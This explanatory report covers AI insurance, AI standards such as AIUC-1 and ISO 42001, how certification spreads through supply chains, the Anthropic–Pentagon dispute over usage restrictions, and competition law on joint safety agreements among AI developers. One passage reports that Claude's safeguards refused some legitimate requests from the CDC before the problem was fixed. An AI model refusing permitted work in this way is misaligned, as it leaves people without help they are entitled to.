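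Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way and want governments to require audits, tests and reports of harm instead. A standard would help with some of these problems, since an auditor can check the old accounts, but it would not help much if nobody knew which safeguards prevent the most harm.

Insurers have had some success in promoting safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication common. Trout adds that an insurer doesn't need precise prices if it can refuse to cover firms without a particular safeguard. Even a crude price based on a firm's size can discourage the firm from expanding a dangerous activity too fast.

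Other evidence for cyber insurance is weaker than it looks. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of large American cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole, which they attribute partly to better loss prevention. But they ranked the insurers by that same share, so the top quarter would have paid out a smaller share even if luck explained all the differences. They also cite a German survey in which losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy, but the insured firms may have been more careful to begin with.

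### AI risks that policies don't mention

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that never mentioned AI. A general liability or cyber policy may cover harm by an AI agent because nobody thought to exclude it. The insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the customer can't be sure the insurer will pay a claim. Under this "silent" cover, a firm also gets no reward for having a certificate or a safety policy, because the insurer never asked about AI.

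Underwriters may overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of respondents thought that their customers managed it adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it appears.

Some insurers are now excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office introduced optional wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. The standard wording applies to any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. It treats a chatbot the same as an agent that moves money, regardless of how careful the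 firm is.

Businesses can buy some insurance specifically for AI risks. According to the Institute for Law & AI, start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are competing to help insurers price and cover these risks. In mid-2026 the largest policies paid up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues estimate that the biggest users of AI will need 10 to 100 times as much, or $500 million to $5 billion.

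Insurers are cautious partly because their customers could all have losses at once. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. A defect in one popular model could affect thousands of firms on the same day, whereas a fire in one town doesn't make a fire in another more likely. Certifying each firm wouldn't remove the shared weakness.

### Four standards and one invented refund

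In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that did not exist. A Canadian tribunal later made the airline honour it. False output of this kind, which developers call hallucination or confabulation, shows how much four current AI standards and frameworks differ:

| | Issued by | What it contains on false output | Revised | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Specific safeguards, such as checking answers against source documents and showing users the source | Every three months | Yes, if the system passes outside tests |
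| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Names the problem and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | Every few years | None |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group | A general control on checking outputs | No known schedule | Yes, but without a required score |
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | No mention; the firm must define and document its own checks | Probably every five years | Yes, but without a required score |

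ISO 42001 lets each firm choose much of the substance, so a certificate can amount to a single-firm commitment that an auditor has checked. An airline could therefore have a certificate and a chatbot that still invented refunds, if the airline had set up and documented a process for checking its system. This flexibility also lets the standard apply to many kinds of AI and keeps it from going out of date whenever testers find a new method of attack.

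AIUC-1 would give an underwriter more evidence, because the chatbot would have to pass a test. It is also more burdensome for firms, which have to keep up with a text that changes every quarter. A chatbot that passed might still invent a policy on a topic the tests didn't cover. AIUC also controls the text alone, whereas a consensus standard needs a committee's agreement.

This comparison comes from a report by Cristian Trout and colleagues. Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which owns AIUC-1, and three other authors are also affiliated with the company. The report discloses the conflict, lists AIUC-1's disadvantages and relies on published texts that readers can check, so its description of the four standards is probably fair. Its advice that insurers should reward firms for adopting good standards deserves more caution, because AIUC would benefit. *Insurance might be the key to making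 AI secure*, which Trout wrote with AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist, makes a similar case. Trout's separate article on when insurance improves safety has the same potential conflict, although AIUC did not fund it.

There is little evidence so far that an AI certificate changes what a firm pays for insurance or what its policy covers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward certified firms, but the discounts they document come from nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity. The evidence would be convincing if an insurer published two prices for the same cover, one for certified firms and one for others. Claims data showing that certified firms had fewer losses would be even stronger evidence. Until then, a firm that buys a certificate mainly to lower its premium can't count on getting a reduction.

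### An insurer that AI developers would own

Ordinary insurers are unlikely to cover the worst accidents that a frontier developer could cause. Trout's contacts in the industry thought a few insurers might offer a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the policy limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million for a typical cyber policy of the same size. Trout expects no cover to be available above about $500 million.

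Trout proposes a mutual insurer like the one nuclear utilities own. Frontier developers would insure each other against catastrophes, share the cost of safety research and lend the mutual their engineers to inspect other members. The mutual would return any surplus to its members, so they would have a direct financial interest in preventing accidents.

Members of a mutual would share the financial losses from an accident as well as the damage to the industry's reputation. If five developers split all losses equally and one causes a $2 billion accident, each pays $400 million, so they have good reason to inspect one another beforehand. But equal sharing also weakens each member's incentive to be careful. A safeguard that costs $4 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of such an accident by half a percentage point saves the group $10 million a year on average, but saves the member that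 installs it only $2 million. That member would rather free-ride, like the five firms with no agreement. The mutual can solve this by checking the safeguard and lowering that member's premium to reflect the reduced risk, which again requires evidence about the individual firm.

Trout doubts that developers will form a mutual without pressure. He suggests that governments require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, from an insurer with a high financial rating. A subsidiary that insured only its parent company would not qualify, because it would have little independence. If the developers failed to cooperate, the government could make existing insurers provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

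Even $2 billion would be far too little for the worst cases. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States at over $10 trillion, more than 5,000 times as much. They suggest adding further layers of coverage above the mutual, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. Insurers there cover roughly the first $500 million, nuclear companies jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that. Money could not compensate anyone for human extinction, but an insurer might still reduce that risk by preventing smaller accidents with similar causes.

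Secrecy would be a serious obstacle, because developers would have to let rivals' engineers examine their newest models. The mutual could employ its own inspectors and keep their findings from members, but it would then lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that make mutuals effective.

The members might also prefer low standards. Courts judge negligence partly by industry custom, so a mutual that insured all frontier developers could save money by discouraging new safeguards, because their adoption would raise what courts expect of every member. Trout proposes making developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were careless, so that the mutual could cut its costs only by preventing accidents.

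## How do shared standards reach vendors?

Standards often spread among vendors because buyers write them into contracts. Suppose a bank buys software only from companies with a certificate for ISO 27001, the information-security standard. A software company that wants the bank's business gets certified. It stores the bank's data with a hosting company, so it puts the same requirement into that contract. The hosting company may do likewise with its own suppliers, so the bank's requirement can bind firms the bank doesn't know about.

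Certification can also save vendors work. Suppose a vendor has 50 customers and spends $2,000 a year answering each one's security questionnaire, for a total of $100,000. If every customer accepts the same certificate instead, and the audit costs $30,000, the vendor saves $70,000. A vendor with ten customers would spend only $20,000 on questionnaires, less than the cost of the audit, but may still need the certificate if its largest customer insists. The saving disappears if buyers ask for the certificate and keep sending questionnaires.

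### How ISO 9000 crossed borders

ISO 9000 is a family of standards for managing quality. It requires a firm to document its procedures and follow them, but does not specify how good the product must be. By December 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries had certificates.

*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) tested a common explanation for this growth with a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. On this account, European firms were the first to seek certificates in large numbers, and they then required their suppliers, including those abroad, to do the same. Once the standard had reached a country this way, firms that didn't export to Europe adopted it too. The survey evidence was consistent with this account. The standard probably helped, because it required certified firms to evaluate their suppliers, and asking for a certificate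 was an easy way to do that.

A certificate is most useful to a buyer who can't easily visit the vendor. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Ann Terlaak (2005) found that American plants were more likely to seek certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, if their buyers were far away or abroad. This suggests that the plants used the certificate to reassure customers who knew little about them.

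Buyers may push some standards harder than others. In *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000*, Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett (2007) compared how the ISO 9000 quality standards and the ISO 14000 environmental standards spread across countries. They found that trade links mattered mainly for ISO 9000, while geography and cultural similarity better explained the spread of the environmental standards. However, Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) cite several studies that identify trade as one driver of early ISO 14001 adoption. Buyers may care more about quality standards because a supplier's faulty parts cost them money, while its pollution mostly harms other people. If so, they will readily demand safeguards that protect themselves, such as protection for their data, but have less reason to demand protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt the public.

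### Five card networks agree on one rulebook

In the early 2000s, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each had their own security programme for businesses that handled card numbers, so a shop that accepted all five cards had to comply with five programmes. In December 2004 the networks jointly adopted the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 they set up a council to maintain it. The standard's twelve requirements include encrypting card data sent over public networks, restricting who can see it and testing security regularly.

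The card networks enforce the standard through contracts with the banks that process card payments, and those banks have contracts with merchants. The largest merchants, generally those with more than six million transactions a year on one network, must have a yearly on-site assessment. Most smaller ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire. The standard also reaches vendors that have no contract with a card network, because it requires merchants to have written agreements with companies that handle card data for them and to check those companies' compliance every year.

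If a merchant breaks the rules, the card network can fine the merchant's bank, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. After hackers stole card data from the retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged two banks more than $13 million. The banks collected the money from Genesco, which sued Visa in 2013. A bank can also stop processing a merchant's cards, which could put many shops out of business. Few industry frameworks can impose such a heavy penalty without a law behind them.

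### Compliant on the day of the audit

Even with such penalties, many companies don't keep up with the standard. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security assessments, has tracked full compliance for years:

| Year | Companies in full compliance |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% |
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |

The first two figures come from eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014). Security Management's *Payment Problems* dates the last figure to 2019 and calls it the third yearly fall in a row. Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) blames a lack of long-term strategy and commitment among business leaders.

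The numbers make companies look more careless than they are, because missing a single requirement counts as failure. A company with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the twelve requirements would meet all twelve only 28% of the time. The sample also isn't typical of shops, since Verizon's assessors mostly examined large multinational firms.

Compliance lapses quickly. According to Violino (2015), only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after an assessor had validated them. A company may tidy up its systems for the assessor and then add a server, change a password rule or skip a security test.

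Critics point out that hackers have stolen card data from certified companies. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for other businesses, passed its assessment in 2008, the same year hackers stole data on up to 130 million cards from it. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, about two months before hackers began stealing data on 40 million cards.

Defenders of the standard usually say that these companies had stopped complying by the time the hackers got in. Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* reports that of all the breached companies Verizon studied, "not a single company was fully PCI DSS-compliant" at the time. This is some evidence that the standard works. If compliance made no difference and a fifth of companies complied, about a fifth of the breached ones should have been compliant too. But Verizon has a commercial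 interest in the answer, and investigators who know that hackers got in will look hard for a lapse, which they can usually find among twelve requirements.

The standard has clearly reached vendors, but it is harder to say whether it has made them much safer. It covers every business that accepts the cards, so nobody has a good comparison group. A certificate that is accurate for one day is also a weak guarantee for the rest of the year.

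The council has responded partly by adding requirements. Verizon (2023) counted 64 new ones in version 4.0 and called it the largest change since 2004. Stricter rules may catch more lapses, but companies also have more requirements that they can fail to maintain between assessments.

### When one buyer writes its own rules

A large buyer can write a requirement to fit the product it is buying and put it in the next contract, without waiting for a standards committee. For instance, a hospital group that buys an AI note-taking tool can forbid the vendor to train models on its patients' records, whereas a general standard may require only that the vendor handle personal data appropriately.

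If every buyer does this, the vendor with 50 customers is back to 50 questionnaires, and some of the requirements may conflict. One customer may require it to keep logs for a year so that investigators can trace a mistake, while another may require it to delete them after 30 days to protect privacy. The vendor then has to run two versions of its system or turn one customer away. Factories that supplied several clothing brands had the same problem with audits like Nike's.

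Some buyers combine the two approaches. Microsoft has its own data protection requirements for suppliers, but it accepts certificates for shared standards such as ISO 27001 as evidence that a supplier meets some of them. The supplier then only has to show separately that it meets the requirements specific to Microsoft.

### What AI buyers ask for

The American government uses a shared standard to buy cloud-based AI services. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an outside assessor checks a cloud service against a common list of security controls, and agencies can reuse the result. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, got authorisation at the programme's highest level in June 2025. The authorisation covers the security of the service, but doesn't establish that the model gives reliable answers or refuses dangerous requests.

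For the model itself, agencies rely more on the developer's own documents. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to ask vendors of large language models for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad output. The rule ensures that vendors have these documents, but each vendor decides most of their content. The office also requires contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, which come from the administration, not an industry standard.

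The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asks for more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. Each time Anthropic supplies a new model, the department and its cloud providers test its security and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic's only role in these tests is to respond to feedback. Few private customers have the resources for similar checks, which is a good reason for them to rely on a shared certificate.

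Less is public about what companies ask of AI vendors, because their contracts are usually private. Buyers do seem to worry about reliability. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. This shows that buyers want reassurance, but not that they insist on a certificate before signing a contract. Many may not know what to ask for, since few have a mature system for governing AI agents. Trout and colleagues want governments to write effective private standards into their purchasing requirements. That could also help smaller buyers, because a vendor certified for a government contract can show the same certificate to other customers.

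### Terms that follow the model

Requirements can also pass from seller to buyer. An AI developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, and a company must accept the policy before it can build a product on one. The company must also keep its own users within the rules, so it usually copies the rules into its terms of service. Anthropic's policy, for example, has extra rules for consumer products that give advice on subjects such as law and health. A qualified professional must review the advice, and the product must disclose that it uses AI.

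A usage policy is a single-firm commitment, but because three developers dominate the market, a rule that one of them adopts can bind thousands of companies at once. The developer can also change the rule quickly. However, a customer that dislikes the rule can move to a competitor, unless the competitors have the same rule.

How well a developer can enforce its policy depends on where the model runs. Anthropic's ordinary commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

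The Department of Defense uses a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, on its own systems. Anthropic can't shut the model down there or see the department's requests, so it might never find out if the department broke the usage policy. The court order calls the policy on those systems "a purely contractual limit".

### Two restrictions the Pentagon would not accept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

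In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. This set one rule for all of the department's AI vendors, and it directly contradicted Anthropic's policy.

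On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The following week, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with its suppliers. The department was shutting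 out one vendor through the same chain of contracts that spreads a standard.

The ban quickly made other customers nervous. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic about it, and a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

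### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down one of the labels and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label in September by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April, the same court had refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, weighing wartime needs against "financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic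 asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

The department has a reasonable argument for wanting no restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that vendors create operational uncertainty when they keep control over lawful military uses. A department official testified that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its restrictions only if the military called the company first, which would be difficult during a battle. The appeals court worried about models shutting down unexpectedly.

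That fear fits the evidence less well. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't alter or disable a model once the department had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Unpredictability is a good reason to test a model, as the department does, but every vendor's model is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Karen Henderson, the judge who later dissented, calling the decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

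Anthropic kept its promise in that it never agreed to sell Claude for the two uses. But it did not get the department to accept the restrictions, and even Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose another vendor. If a rival's model does the same work without the restrictions, Anthropic has lost business and the public has gained little protection. The appeals court's ruling may also discourage other vendors from doing the same. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department, which would take away one of the few ways a lone vendor can apply pressure.

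Anthropic had some bargaining power because its product was hard to replace. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally labelled the company a risk, a senior defence official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity skills, and journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it. A vendor with an ordinary product would probably have had to give in or leave the market.

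A shared restriction would have been harder to overcome, because Hegseth could not have turned to other vendors if every leading developer had refused the same two uses. But he could still have tried to use the Defense Production Act, so even a united industry might have lost this dispute. The same refusal would probably have worked against an ordinary corporate customer, since private buyers don't have that power.

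## When does a shared safety rule break competition law or shut out rivals?

American and European competition law treats an agreement between rivals much more strictly than the same decision by one firm, which gives single-firm commitments a legal advantage over industry frameworks. Anthropic was free to refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes because it decided alone. If the leading developers had agreed among themselves to refuse, their agreement could have been an illegal boycott.

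The law makes this distinction because customers can leave a firm that acts alone. When Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, anyone who wanted a better model sooner could turn to OpenAI or Google. If all three had agreed on the delay, customers would have lost that choice. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, therefore covers only agreements. A firm acting alone may generally choose its customers, postpone a product or copy a rival's safety policy, unless it does so to gain or protect a monopoly.

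A boycott can be illegal even when its participants mean well. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1990, even though better pay might have led to a better defence for their clients. AI developers that jointly refused to help with mass surveillance would have a stronger case, because they would be giving up income instead of demanding more, but they would still be taking a legal risk.

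### Outright bans and the rule of reason

American courts condemn some agreements whatever the reasons for them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists them as direct restraints on prices, output and competitive bidding, and agreements to divide up a market. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing innovation. The firms can then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by letting them develop something none could develop alone. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

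Private plaintiffs who win a competition case can collect three times their damages. If a joint delay cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, the damages would be $200 million, tripled to $600 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one of the firms. The government can also prosecute companies and executives for the worst offences.

An agreement that restricts competition can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to careless designs and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had made a "basic policy" choice in favour of competition, so firms could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

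*Professional Engineers* doesn't rule out every shared safety rule. Firms can argue that a standard improves competition by helping customers tell safe products from dangerous ones. It is harder to defend a standard because it benefits people who aren't customers. Suppose an agreement costs customers $50 million in higher prices, gives them safety worth $20 million and protects other people from $100 million of harm. Society gains $70 million, but a court that counted only the effects on customers would find a loss of $30 million. Safeguards against an AI catastrophe could easily fit this pattern, since most of the people they protect are not customers.

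### Carmakers that agreed not to do better

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for holding back pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation as a way to solve the smog problem, and they shared patents free of charge. The government alleged that since 1953 they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing the equipment. In 1964, for instance, the industry planned to install exhaust controls on its 1967 models in California. After the state approved devices made by other firms, the carmakers installed controls on their 1966 models.

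The carmakers settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They agreed not to restrain competition in pollution controls, to stop exchanging confidential research on those controls, and to license the shared patents free of charge to anyone who asked.

A European case had a clearer outcome. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted other parts of the same technical talks, such as a common design for the opening where drivers add the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

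Both cases concerned a ceiling on safety effort. A minimum standard is easier to defend because each firm can still compete by exceeding it.

### What the EU allows

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place.

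The Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements, meaning agreements between competitors, explain how it applies these rules. A new chapter covers sustainability, which includes aims such as cutting pollution and protecting human rights. The Commission is unlikely to object to a shared sustainability standard if:

- any interested competitor can help to write it
- no firm has to adopt it
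- firms that adopt it may do more than it requires
- firms exchange only the sensitive commercial information that the standard needs
- outsiders can adopt it later without discrimination
- it does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market

The guidelines define sustainability broadly but don't mention AI safety, so developers can't be sure that the chapter covers them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also have a combined market share far above the 20% limit, so they would have to show that their standard had no significant effect on price or quality. A shared test might qualify, but an agreement to withhold better models probably wouldn't. A standard that fails these conditions can still be legal if it passes the full Article 101 assessment.

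European law allows somewhat more room than American law for counting benefits to the wider public. The Commission can count them if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the customers harmed by the agreement. In the earlier example, customers lost $30 million overall. If they received $30 million of the $100 million in wider protection, they would break even, which is enough for the Commission to find that they received a fair share.

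### How rivals captured two standards bodies

A competitor can also use a safety standard to keep another firm's product off the market. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler when the water ran low. A vice-president of the leading rival, McDonnell & Miller, sat on the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply implying that they were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to discourage customers from buying the device, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for scrap value.

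Although the society had gained nothing, the Supreme Court held it liable in 1982 because the two men had acted with its apparent authority. The Court reasoned that a society has good reason to prevent such abuses if it may have to pay for them.

In *Allied Tube* (1988), the steel industry kept a competing product out of a safety code by packing a vote, without breaking the rules. The National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires in the National Electrical Code. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel tubing, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence the governments that would adopt the code, which is normally legal. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the association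 was a private body whose members included firms with an economic interest in the result.

Congress made standards bodies less exposed to such lawsuits in 2004, when it passed the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. Courts must now judge a body's standard-setting by the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work within 90 days of starting pays only actual damages if it loses, instead of triple damages.

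The 2004 act protects only bodies with open, balanced procedures and a right of appeal. Federal agencies look for similar procedures when they adopt a standard. The act doesn't protect the companies that take part, or cover agreements on prices or market shares. To qualify, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have to give outsiders a real say, and its founders could still face triple damages for their own conduct.

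### Soy traders and banks under pressure

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, objected to the features that had made the Soy Moratorium effective. In August 2025, its investigators opened a case against the traders and ordered them to suspend the pact. They argued that competitors who bought most of the crop were sharing sensitive information and jointly deciding which soy to refuse. CADE's tribunal postponed the suspension until January 2026, and a Supreme Court judge then froze the case.

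The court's August 2026 ruling upheld both the pact and the state laws against it, and ended the pending cases, including those at CADE, according to Folhapress' *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja* (2026). But the pact is largely defunct because the traders had already left. Sá Pessoa notes that the traders' association now refers to the Moratorium in the past tense, while the soy farmers of Mato Grosso have promised to fight any agreement that recreates it.

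The Net-Zero Banking Alliance ended without any ruling on whether it was legal. Banks founded it in 2021, and more than 140 eventually promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. In 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks. Critics accused the members of conspiring to deny credit to fossil-fuel companies. All six banks left between December 2024 and January 2025. The alliance relaxed its rules that spring, but several large European banks left too, and in October 2025 the remaining members voted to close it.

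The alliance was much looser than the Moratorium, since each bank set its own targets and the banks had no common list of customers to refuse. That weakens the cartel accusation, but the alliance still failed. Besides the legal threat, Donald Trump's election and waning interest in climate policy probably contributed. Banks can keep their own climate targets after leaving a joint scheme, but they won't necessarily do so. Wells Fargo dropped its main ones in February 2025.

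### What AI developers could agree on

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, surveys possible forms of cooperation between AI developers, from sharing reports of accidents to pausing together. Their legal risks differ greatly:

| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about attacks and accidents | Low | It doesn't limit what anyone builds or sells |
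| Use the same safety test | Fairly low | It helps customers compare models, though a rival could rig the test |
| Withhold any model that fails the test | Moderate to high | It limits output, but resembles an ordinary product-safety standard |
| Pause development together | High | It directly limits output and innovation |

Sharing information about incidents is the easiest to defend. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyberattack information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. An AI developer's incident report, however, could also reveal to rivals when the developer plans to release a model or what the model will be able to do. An independent body could remove such details before passing the report on.

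Joint testing raises the same problem. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics, drawing on an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, suggests that fear of competition law may help explain this limit. The companies also had a commercial reason to keep their unreleased models from each other.

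A shared threshold carries more legal risk when it determines what firms do. If developers agree only on how to measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, each can still decide how to respond to the result. But if they agree not to release any model above a certain score, they limit what customers can buy, and they would need to show that the limit keeps dangerous products off the market and is no stricter than necessary. A threshold set by an outside body through an open procedure would be easier to defend than one agreed privately between three companies.

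A joint pause is the hardest to defend, because the firms would be agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They could argue that a pause, unlike the carmakers' conduct, would increase safety effort. But *Professional Engineers* makes it difficult to argue that competition is too dangerous, and a court might condemn the pause without a full rule-of-reason analysis.

Commitments that depend on what competitors do create a problem under competition law. Lawfare quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If rivals make matching promises, a court could treat them as an offer and an acceptance, which together form an agreement.

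### A lawsuit built from public statements

Four consumers made that argument in *Buist v. Anthropic*, which they filed in California on 18 September 2026. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

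Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs cite no internal documents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay saying that some safety talks between developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, another OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs call this an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

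The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they may not need to. Their harder task is to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, since firms can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace. They must also show that subscribers lost something, for example by getting a better model later than they otherwise would have. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because it is expensive to defend and the companies' own remarks about legal risk become evidence against them.

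Government encouragement would not necessarily protect the companies. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought surplus petrol to raise prices, even though federal officials knew of the plan and did not object. The White House pact therefore gives the companies that signed it no immunity, though its promises of audits and internal controls carry much less legal risk than a pause.

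The Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between firms to address a threat to national defence, and gives participants a legal defence against competition claims. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.

### Should Congress grant an exemption?

AI developers have had little official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them. The agencies later opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked them in May to cover AI safety and security.

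Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would go further. It would create a defence for developers that collaborate in good faith and solely to address certain AI security risks, according to Senator Schiff's office (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). A major concern is distillation, in which a foreign company trains its model on the answers of an American one. According to PRIA, a website that summarises legislation, the bill would also protect limited joint delays. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and a court could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the security risk worse. Someone could still sue, but the companies would win if they proved they had met the conditions.

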